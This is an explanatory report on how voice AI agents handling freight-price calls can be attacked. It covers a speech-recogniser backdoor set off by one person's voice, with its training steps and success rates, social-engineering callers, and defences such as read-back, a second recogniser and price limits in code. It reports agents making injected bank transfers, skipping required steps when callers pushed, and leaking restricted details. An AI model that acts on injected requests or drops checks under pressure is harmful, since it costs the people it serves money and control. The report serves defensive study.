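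If the low-frequency wave overloaded the haulier's microphone, it would distort his speech before the filter could remove the wave, and the line would carry the distorted speech. The digital tests don't cover that possibility. A meeting-room device that sends its microphone's full frequency range to a model is more exposed, although its maker could add a filter to remove low frequencies at almost no cost.

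## Poisoned speech recognisers and spoken manipulation

The attacks described so far all add something to the sound. An attacker who can tamper with the speech recogniser before the shipper installs it doesn't need to add anything, because the recogniser itself will produce the wrong words. An attacker with no technical skill can phone the agent and try to persuade it.

### A backdoor triggered by one person's voice

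In most earlier audio backdoors, the trigger that activates the hidden behaviour was an added sound, such as birdsong, footsteps or an ultrasonic tone, so the attacker had to get that sound into the victim's audio. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by using one person's ordinary voice as the trigger. The recogniser writes what the attacker wants when that person speaks, but transcribes other people more or less as usual.

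The attacker has to control part of the model's training, so they could be a dishonest supplier, an employee, or someone who has broken into the training process. The attacker also needs recordings of the target, but two minutes of real speech were enough when the researchers added synthetic speech in a cloned voice. A podcast interview with the haulier would provide enough. Once the shipper has installed the model, the attacker needs no access to the calls.

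The training has two stages. A recogniser should write the same words whoever says them, so its makers have little reason to teach it to tell voices apart. The first stage does this by minimising

L = L_transcription + λ · L_speaker.

The first loss falls as the transcripts become more accurate, the second falls as the model gets better at identifying the speaker, and λ sets the balance between them. The second stage pairs the target's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with correct ones.

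Recognisers retain a lot of information about the speaker even without the first stage. When that stage was skipped, a simple classifier could still identify the target from the model's internal features about 98% of the time. The first stage makes that information much more prominent. Copying a single late layer from the two-stage model into the one-stage model made the backdoor work on 12 of 16 recordings where it had previously failed.

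### How often the backdoor worked

In the simplest test, the model had to write "I am hacked" whenever the actress Judi Dench spoke. Krčo and colleagues tried this on a medium-sized version of Whisper, on Nvidia's recogniser Parakeet, and on two sizes of the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni. They tested with real recordings from sessions not used in training. The last two columns show the word error rate on ordinary speech before and after the attack. FLEURS is a speech collection not used in training.

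| Model | Dench's recordings that triggered the phrase | Other people's recordings that did | Errors on audiobooks | Errors on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 3.46% to 4.15% | 6.69% to 13.24% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% to 3.05% | 9.2% to 10.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 3.54% to 3.88% | 5.87% to 30.92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 5.75% to 1.87% | 9.90% to 26.32% |

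Dench was an unusually easy target. With four other actors, the average success rate on Whisper-medium was between 50% and 68%. People with similar voices could also set off the backdoor by accident. Among the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to Naomi Watts's, 10.9% of recordings triggered the phrase.

A second test added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer after the target's own words in the transcript. The researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and three Claude models, which had access to a simulated bank. Antipov (2026) reported the test in *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* ("You said 'hello', and the AI heard 'transfer $5,000'"), although the request did not replace the person's words.

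| Recogniser | Request added | GPT-4o made the transfer | Sonnet | Haiku | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 48.9% | 76.0% |

The agents' rates cover only transcripts that already contained the request, so estimating how often the target's speech would lead to a transfer requires multiplying the rates for the two stages. The result is about 77% for Whisper-medium and Opus (0.932 × 0.823) and about 38% for Qwen and Haiku. The agents had little basis for flagging the false request, because it reached them as part of the user's own message.

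Changing a price inside a sentence would be harder, because the false transcript has to depend on what the person says. The nearest test reversed the target's meaning by adding or removing a word such as "not". This worked on only 35% of suitable recordings, and the recogniser's error rate on FLEURS rose to 19.7%. A backdoor that added "make it twenty-four hundred" to whatever the haulier said would be closer to the transfer test, but nobody has tried it.

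A phone line may or may not stop the attack. When Krčo and colleagues limited the audio to telephone frequencies, the success rate for Dench fell from 90.2% to 53.2%. The lower figure is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the backdoor must have almost never worked in one run and nearly always worked in another. An attacker could train several versions, test them on telephone-quality recordings and deliver the one that worked.

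### Whether a buyer would notice

An accuracy test could show that something had gone wrong, but not what. Whisper's error rate rose by only 0.7 percentage points on audiobooks from the same collection that had supplied speech for the first stage. On FLEURS the rate nearly doubled, but a buyer would notice this only by testing the original Whisper as well. Even then, a shipper who had paid a contractor to adapt the model to freight calls might attribute the increase to the adaptation. The phrase itself never appeared in Whisper's transcripts of the three standard test collections. The altered Qwen models were easier to catch because they wrote "I am hacked" for 26% and 19% of the FLEURS recordings.

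Testing for suspicious behaviour has a similar weakness. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of hidden behaviour in a text-based agent, reports that its own test passed a flawed model because all the test prompts followed one pattern. A shipper would have to test the recogniser with the haulier's voice, without knowing that he was the target. It could do this by running old calls from every regular carrier through the new recogniser and looking for sentences in the transcripts that nobody said.

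Checking the training data is no more reliable. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a typewriter click as the trigger in a model that transcribes speech and also estimates the speaker's age, gender and emotion. The transcription backdoor worked 99.2% of the time, and accuracy on clean speech did not drop. They then tried a standard filter that sorts training examples into two groups, hoping to isolate the poisoned ones, but it mostly separated men from women. The filter did isolate the poisoned examples when it used four groups, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, and a defender would not know when to stop.

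Retraining worked better. After Krčo and colleagues trained the altered Whisper further on clean speech, the backdoor worked on at most 2.3% of the target's recordings, even when the new data did not include the target's voice. Retraining was less effective on Qwen, where the backdoor's average success rate fell only from 46% to 32% with one of the clean collections. Fortier and colleagues found that their transcription backdoor disappeared when they reused the poisoned audio encoder in a system trained on clean data, although a backdoor in emotion recognition still worked 63.5% of the time.

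A shipper that runs Whisper could therefore remove this backdoor by training the model on its own calls. But if an outside contractor does the last round of training, a dishonest employee there can add the backdoor during that round.

Disguising the caller's voice before transcription also cut the attack's success rate to below 13% in every test. But when the researchers included disguised recordings in the poisoned training data, the rate rose again to between 53% and 99%.

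### Attackers who only talk

*Aegis* tested voice agents against callers who had no special audio or access to the model. Researchers at Fordham University and IBM Research built agents for a bank's call centre, a company's IT support desk and a logistics dispatcher. GPT-4o played the attacker and spoke with a synthetic voice. It took on roles such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person, adapted to each reply, and had ten turns to succeed. Another model judged the transcript.

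The agents ran on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2 Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Each model was tested in two setups, one where the agent could read customer records directly and one where it could only query an intermediate layer and use the results. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the models.

| Attack | Example | Direct access | Queries only |
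|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Posing as a customer | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | Getting the agent to reveal account details | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Obtaining a higher credit limit | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | Having the agent record false delivery instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | Getting jokes or help with homework | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

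The zeros occur because the agent can only submit the caller's answer for checking. It cannot read the customer's security answer, so it cannot accidentally reveal it or decide that a wrong answer is close enough. The result does not cover a caller who has stolen the right answer, because the software would accept it.

Restricting access was much less effective against the other attacks, which rely on the agent agreeing to something. Data poisoning became slightly more successful against all five GPT and Gemini models. Resource abuse had the highest success rates but was the least harmful, because an agent that explains photosynthesis to a caller wastes only a little time. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) similarly criticises success rates for counting a loss of ¥50 the same as a loss of ¥40,000.

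For a shipper, data poisoning and privilege escalation matter most. A haulier might claim that a colleague had already agreed to $2,400, or that he qualified for a special rate. The study doesn't measure how often such claims would work. Its logistics agent could quote rates and create loads but had no tool for recording a negotiated price, and the study doesn't break down its results by type of business.

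The setup probably made some attacks easier than they would be in practice. The agents had instructions never to refuse to help, and according to a note on the bank's credit-limit tool, the tool may approve requests automatically during such tests. A real bank would presumably have its own software decide whether to approve them.

The exact percentages also deserve some caution. Five roles with ten attempts each make 50 attempts per attack, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%. Most of the published rates are not, so the description of the trials must be incomplete.

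Three human callers got past identity checks more often than GPT-4o's synthetic callers. Against agents with direct access, the humans succeeded 17.7% of the time on average, compared with 13.5% for the synthetic callers. This is weak evidence because only three people took part, but the humans did better against all seven models.

### Newer agents refuse more, but still give things away

The models in *Aegis* are now old. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 newer voice agents in the role of a bank employee who handles lost and stolen cards. The researchers all work for Veris AI, which sells the simulation platform they used. Each agent handled the same 100 simulated calls three times, and in 32 of the 100 the caller pressed the agent to break a rule.

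The agents resisted the most direct attempts at manipulation. They behaved correctly in all 33 calls in which the caller tried to use a branch manager to bypass the rules, and in 32 of 33 calls with an instruction meant to override the agent's own. They were much worse at withholding information from callers who had failed the identity check. A caller who learns that the address was right and the phone number wrong has one less detail to guess, but when callers asked which detail was wrong, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly.

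A negotiating agent could reveal its spending limit in the same way. Suppose the haulier suspects that the limit is between $1,800 and $2,200, and the agent truthfully tells him whether each price he suggests is within it. If the limit is $2,000, the agent says yes to $2,000, then no to $2,100, $2,050 and $2,025, so four questions narrow the range from $400 to $25. Hiding the limit in a separate tool, as Popoca Moran and colleagues did, would not prevent this if the agent passes on every answer. The formula in the freight study by Nguyen and colleagues is safer, because the broker accepts only a price it was about to offer anyway.

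### What each attacker needs

The table compares the attackers with someone who computes a perturbation.

| | Computed perturbation | Poisoned recogniser | Spoken manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Usually its parameters or those of a close relative, sometimes only many test requests | Control of part of its training | None |
| Access to the audio | A recording to alter, or a loudspeaker near the microphone | None after installation | An ordinary phone call |
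| Knowledge of the victim | Sometimes the exact words in advance | A few minutes of the target's speech | A believable story |
| Sound on the call | Altered, though people may not notice | Unaltered | Unaltered |

A haulier who wants a better price would choose spoken manipulation, since it costs nothing and he is on the call anyway. A poisoned recogniser suits someone who wants to harm a particular person or company over many calls. With a poisoned recogniser, a shipper who kept the audio could also discover the fraud later, because the haulier clearly says the right price in the recording, whereas the transcript alone would support the false price.

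### Checking where a model came from

Provenance checks try to establish who made a model and what has changed in it since. They could expose a poisoned recogniser, but current checks have large gaps. They do not protect against perturbations or persuasive callers, which work even on models that nobody has tampered with.

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that it does not show the file is harmless, because a dishonest publisher can sign a model with a backdoor just as easily as a clean one. They studied the compressed language models that people download to run on their own computers, not speech recognisers. The original developer may sign the full model, but somebody else usually makes the compressed copy.

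One solution is to repeat the compression and check that the result is identical, bit for bit. None of the 198 popular collections Liu and Tsai examined recorded enough information for an outsider to do this. This is partly a record-keeping problem. In a small trial, the researchers worked out the missing settings and recreated seven of eight files exactly. But a match shows only that a copy is faithful, and if the original has a backdoor, repeating the process exactly will reproduce it.

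Adapting a recogniser also makes tampering harder to detect. According to *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), any change to a model's parameters changes the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. A mismatched hash therefore looks the same whether a contractor has taught the recogniser the names of truck stops or added a backdoor. The same paper warns that anyone who redistributes a model can falsify its written description. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a more ambitious approach, in which developers prove that a model went through a particular training process. Until that is practical, a shipper can at least download Whisper from its original publisher, check the hash and do any further training itself.

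### Comparing transcripts and keeping authority elsewhere

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports detecting computed perturbations with more than 98% accuracy by comparing the transcripts of two recognisers. This method should also work against a poisoned recogniser. A second recogniser from an unrelated supplier would not contain the same backdoor, so a request for $5,000 produced by the backdoor would appear in only one transcript. Krčo and colleagues did not test this, and it would fail if both suppliers had built their products on the same poisoned model. It would also not detect a caller's lie, because both recognisers would transcribe the lie correctly.

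Keeping authority out of the conversation is the only one of these defences that helps in all three cases. If separate software decides which prices the agent may accept, the source of a bad number doesn't matter. The same software could require confirmation through another channel, such as a text message to the haulier's registered number. Antipov recommends an independent channel for risky operations, and *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a benchmark of scams against personal AI agents, calls for better use of independent verification. A text message would expose a false price from a poisoned recogniser because the haulier would see a number he never said. It would not stop a haulier who had talked the agent into paying too much, because he would confirm the price.

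The software also has to enforce the confirmation, because agents skip steps when callers push. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents had to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When the caller insisted on a replacement without the freeze, the agents followed the rule in only 1 of 33 calls. A haulier in a hurry, meaning no harm, might get an agent to skip the read-back just as easily.

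## A misheard price range: one negotiation worked through

Suppose a haulier phones a freight broker's AI agent about a load. The broker has told the agent to pay no more than $2,400, which is also what the load is worth to the broker. The haulier asks for "eighteen to twenty-one hundred", and the agent settles at the midpoint of whatever range it hears. The call, the prices and the agent's simple rule are invented, but they let us calculate what a misheard range would cost.

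### What a wrong range costs

If L and H are the lowest and highest prices the agent hears, it pays

(L + H) / 2,

provided that this is no more than $2,400. Otherwise it ends the call.

| What the agent hears | Midpoint | Result | Broker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 to $2,100 (correct) | $1,950 | Pays $1,950 | None |
| $1,800 to $2,400 | $2,100 | Pays $2,100 | $150 |
| $2,100 to $2,400 | $2,250 | Pays $2,250 | $300 |
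| $2,800 to $3,100 | $2,950 | Walks away | $450 |

In the last case, the broker gives up a load that is worth $2,400 to it and that the haulier would have moved for $1,950, so it loses $450. If it then finds another truck for $2,200, the loss falls to $250.

The limit keeps the agent from overpaying by more than $450, but it doesn't block wrong prices between $1,950 and $2,400. Lowering the limit to $2,100 would cut the largest possible overpayment to $150, but the broker would also lose honest hauliers who need $2,200.

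A different bargaining rule would not necessarily help. An agent that offered the lowest price in the range would pay $2,100 instead of $1,800, again $300 too much. An agent that used the pricing formula of Nguyen and colleagues would probably lose less, because the haulier's quote doesn't affect its offers.

If the agent hears a range that is too low, such as $1,500 to $1,800, it offers $1,650. The haulier will probably refuse and repeat his price, so this mistake delays the negotiation by only a few seconds.

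### Who would gain

The haulier has little reason to tamper with the agent's audio input. If he wants $2,250, he can ask for "twenty-one to twenty-four hundred" and get the same midpoint without equipment or fraud. A false price wouldn't protect him from competition either, since the agent would compare it with other hauliers' quotes as it would a genuine one.

Altered sound could still help him if it made the agent do something it would refuse to do when asked. For example, if he learned the broker's limit, he could hold out for $2,400 instead of settling for $1,950. A hidden instruction might get the agent to reveal the limit, but so might a series of ordinary questions about which prices are acceptable.

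He could also profit because people hear the recording differently from the agent. Suppose he says "eighteen to twenty-one hundred" but alters the sound so that the agent hears "fifteen to sixteen hundred". The agent picks him over rivals who are cheaper than his spoken quote and books the load at $1,550. He then sends an invoice for $2,100 and plays the recording as proof of his quote. Saying a low price aloud wouldn't work, because the low price would be on the recording. The trick fails if the agent states the price and he has to accept it during the same call.

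A rival has a clearer motive. Suppose his costs are $2,000, so he can't beat a price of $1,950. If noise near the first haulier's phone makes the agent hear $2,800 to $3,100, or give up, the rival can offer to move the load for $2,300 and make $300. An untargeted attack is enough, because he doesn't need the agent to hear any particular number.

A middleman who forwards the haulier's voicemail and handles the payment could collect $2,250 from the broker, pass on $1,950 and keep the $300 difference. If the broker trusts him, he can name the higher price himself. If the broker insists on hearing the haulier, a cloned voice would be easier to make than a perturbation and would fool both people and the agent. The perturbation has an advantage only if the haulier might hear the recording later, because he would still hear the words he said.

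A dishonest supplier of the speech recogniser would gain more by raising a competitor's prices than a friend's, since the friend could ask for higher prices himself. A backdoor triggered by the competitor's voice could add $1,000 to each of his quotes, and he would keep losing loads without knowing why.

No study appears to have tested this reasoning, and it covers only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to disrupt the broker's business doesn't need to profit from any single call.

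### Ordinary mistakes with spoken numbers

Mistakes with spoken numbers are common even without an attacker, so a broker that finds a wrong price should suspect an ordinary mistake first.

People make these mistakes too. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a doctor who phoned in an order for 15 mg of a drug and a nurse who heard 50 mg. The patient's blood pressure dropped sharply. In another case, a patient said she took "five 30 mg" tablets and the doctor wrote down 530 mg. A price range creates the same risk because it also puts two numbers next to each other.

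In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on financial questions that 90 people had recorded for NatWest, a British bank. A language model then turned each transcript into a tool call. The average word error rate was 6.0% on clean audio and 12.9% on simulated telephone audio. The recognisers got the number of days right in most cases, but they repeatedly turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six". A customer who asked about the last 60 days then received a confident answer about the last 16 or 6. Haq and colleagues consider this worse than no answer, which would at least prompt the customer to try again.

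Error rates also depend on the speaker's accent and on how the recogniser handles live speech. When the recogniser Qwen3-ASR processed whole recordings, its average error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%, close to its rate for other groups. When it processed one-second chunks to imitate a live call, the rate rose to 22.2% for Scottish speakers but stayed near 13% for the other groups.

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test with 129 hours of role-played English calls in 14 accents, also found large gaps between accents, even for recognisers that did well on average. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which covers African-accented English, most models had word error rates above 40% on names, numbers and spoken financial commands. A broker that treated every odd price as a possible attack would therefore suspect some honest hauliers far more often than others.

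Other mistakes change a number by a factor of ten. *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted Whisper to payments in Nepali, but the adapted model still got one number wrong in 25 of 60 test recordings. The most common error was a missing or extra zero, such as 50,000 for 5,000. A price limit would stop an agent from paying ten times too much, and a haulier would object if offered a tenth of his price.

Confusing "fifteen" with "fifty" is less dangerous in freight than in medicine, because nobody asks for "fifty hundred" dollars. It would usually affect the end of a price, as in "eighteen fifteen" and "eighteen fifty", which differ by $35. A broker has more reason to investigate when "eighteen to twenty-one hundred" becomes "twenty-one to twenty-four hundred", because the words that changed don't sound alike.

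A pattern across calls would be better evidence of an attack. If ordinary mistakes raised and lowered prices equally often, ten mistakes would all favour the same haulier only once in 1,024 cases. But among 1,000 hauliers with ten mistakes each, at least one would probably show this pattern by chance. Ordinary mistakes can also go mostly in one direction, as they did with "60" in the NatWest recordings, so the broker would have to compare the haulier with others who speak similarly, which it can do only if it keeps the audio.

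### Protections outside the model

Unlike detectors inside the model and requests for a second recording, the protections in the table can work without detecting anything unusual in the audio or the model's behaviour.

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | A misheard price, if the caller corrects it | A mistake the caller is happy to accept | Seconds per call | Tested in hospitals and on voice agents, but not with prices |
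| Written confirmation | A wrong price in the broker's records, or a "yes" the caller never said | A mistake the caller is happy to accept | A delay until the caller can read it | No test on voice agents found |
| Price limit in code | Any price above the limit | Any wrong price below it | Lost deals if the limit is too low | Used in a test of phone agents, but its effect on misheard prices not measured |
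| Second recogniser | Errors that only one recogniser makes | Shared errors and lies | Computation and many false alarms | Tested on computed perturbations, but not with prices |
| Human approval | Wrong prices above a threshold | Wrong prices below it | Staff time and waiting | No test found |

Doctors at a children's hospital in Cincinnati tested read-back by comparing spoken orders with what their colleagues had entered into the computer. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 9.1% of 70 orders contained errors without read-back, and none of 75 did with it. (9.1% of 70 is not a whole number, so one of these figures must be slightly off.) If read-back had made no difference, the chance of 75 correct orders in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. The true error rate with read-back could still be as high as about 4%.

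AI agents benefit less. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, had four configurations of commercial voice models collect details such as names, dates and phone numbers from a simulated caller. Each of the 200 tasks ran in ordinary conditions, in heavy noise, and with frequent interruptions. When the agents decided for themselves how to check a detail, they completed 14% to 41% of tasks correctly in all three conditions. When instructed to ask for spelling, read the answer back, correct it and get confirmation, they completed 37% to 54%, but calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. A text version of the agent completed all 200 tasks, so most of the difficulty came from speech.

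The ten kinds of detail did not include prices. The closest to prices were phone numbers, and without the instructions, the agents got those right in all three conditions 47% of the time.

The agents also failed to fix many errors after checking them. When an agent's first answer was wrong and it only read the answer back, the final answer was right 26% of the time, compared with 10% when it did nothing to repair the error. Ray and Barres caution that the agents chose when to check, so the calls in the two groups may differ in other ways. The agents often stuck to the wrong answer or invented a new one, even though the simulated caller always corrected them accurately.

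The agent can also misspeak during a read-back. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, found that agents sometimes dropped digits or swapped characters when speaking. An agent could record $2,250 but say "twenty-one fifty", and the haulier would confirm a different price from the one in the broker's system. Reading digits separately may help. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* advises prescribers to follow "fifteen milligrams" with "one five milligrams".

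In the invented call, it matters when the agent reads the price back. If it asks "You want $2,100 to $2,400, is that right?" before making an offer, an honest haulier will correct the range. If it reads back only the final $2,250, he hears a price better than any he asked for and has to point out the mistake unprompted.

The agent should also ask the haulier to repeat the price instead of accepting a "yes", because a bystander could inject a "yes" more easily. A perturbation computed for his original sentence probably wouldn't work on the repetition, although a poisoned recogniser could mistranscribe both.

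Agents could save time by checking only doubtful prices. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) gives the example of an assistant that asks "Do you mean thirteen or thirty?" when the two transcripts are about equally likely. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) predicted which words would become clearer if repeated. Asking speakers to repeat only those words reduced the word error rate by up to 24%. But when they set the system so that 70% of its alarms were correct, it found only 10% to 49% of the errors, depending on the set of recordings.

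An attacked model can give a wrong price with high confidence, so reading back every price is safer than reading back only the low-confidence ones. If one call in 100 contains a $300 mistake that a read-back would fix, reading prices back saves an average of $3 per call.

Software should require the check, because people skip it even when lives are at stake. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, a study of emergency care, found that staff confirmed only 111 of 151 spoken medication orders this way.

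The timing of a correction also matters. In *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that hears "fifty Oak Street" instead of "fifteen" and sends a parcel to the wrong address. They count this as a failure even if the assistant later cancels the order. They propose replacing the number with silence in a copy of the recording and checking whether the agent asks for the number before acting. A broker could run the same test on a price, but Ivry and colleagues have not yet tried their method on real agents.

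**Written confirmation.** A text message avoids errors in the agent's speech and reveals a "yes" that someone else injected. If it shows both the range the agent heard and the agreed price, the haulier can see where a mistake came from. But he may be driving and unable to read it, and the broker may lose the truck if it waits for his reply.

The price limit in code can also restrict how much the agent raises its offer each time. The tool that Popoca Moran and colleagues gave their agents also enforced decreasing concessions, which presumably means that each increase in the offer had to be smaller than the one before. Suppose the agent in the invented call has offered $1,700 and then $1,800. Its next increase must be less than $100, so it can't jump to $2,250 after hearing a false range. The tool would have to apply the same rule when the agent accepts a price, or the agent could still accept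 $2,250 if the haulier proposed it.

Recognisers often fail on different recordings. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, 23 of 326 clips caused an error rate above 30% in exactly one system. A second recogniser would probably expose such a failure. The software would have to convert the numbers in both transcripts to numerals before comparing them, since 14% to 31% of the English words counted as errors were only numbers in a different format, such as "twenty-one hundred" for "2,100".

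False alarms are the main drawback. If two recognisers each got one amount in eight wrong, like the Spanish cascades, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would make a mistake in

1 − (7/8)⁴ = 41%

of price ranges, because each recogniser has to get two amounts right.

If a person has to approve any price above $2,200, the agent can't pay $2,250 on its own. An attacker who knows the threshold could aim for $2,199, which would still cost the broker $249. The reviewer should listen to the recording, because the haulier's real quote is still audible if the perturbation is one people can't notice. This adds work for staff who may already receive too many calls. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that misheard phone numbers and similar errors caused avoidable transfers from agents to people in telecom and retail.

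### Who bears the loss in law

The broker can't escape a contract merely because no employee approved it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that US states have adopted, a person can form a contract with an "electronic agent" even if nobody reviews what the agent does. The official commentary treats the agent as a tool of whoever uses it.

Section 10 covers changes and errors in electronic records. A voicemail or recorded call can count as an electronic record, but an unrecorded conversation does not. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, applies to errors that occur "in a transmission between the parties", and it is unclear whether this includes a mistake by the software that receives the call.

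If section 10 does apply, agreeing on a checking procedure can protect the broker. Suppose the haulier has agreed with the broker to check a text message containing the price. The agent sends the message, but the haulier ignores it. If reading it would have revealed the error, the broker can refuse to be bound by the wrong price.

The section also protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's agent. If the haulier says "nineteen hundred" but means "twenty-nine hundred", and the agent gives him no chance to correct himself, he can back out of the deal. To do so, he must tell the broker promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning anything he received, and not have benefited from the deal. The parties can't waive this rule by contract, so a broker has a legal reason to use read-back as well as a practical one.

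This protection doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. If the agent mishears the haulier and no agreed procedure applies, the ordinary law of mistake does. In American contract law, when only one party was mistaken, that party can sometimes cancel the contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party bears the risk. Here the haulier asked for at most $2,100 and was offered $2,250, so he had reason to suspect a mistake. The broker could make this argument if it had the recording, but a court might decide that the broker took the risk by using the agent, and few brokers would sue over $300.

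An injected "yes" is different because, under section 9 of the Act, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person only if it was that person's act. A recorded voice can count as a signature if the speaker intends it as one, but a word that a rival plays into the haulier's phone is not the haulier's act. He would still have to show that he didn't say it.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations body for trade law, takes a similar approach for countries that choose to adopt it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot avoid responsibility just because the result was unexpected. Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, so a broker could be responsible for its agent's offer and still argue that the contract rests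 on a mistake.

Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May. A broker could already add a term to its contracts with hauliers that makes a spoken price binding on either side only once the haulier confirms it in writing.
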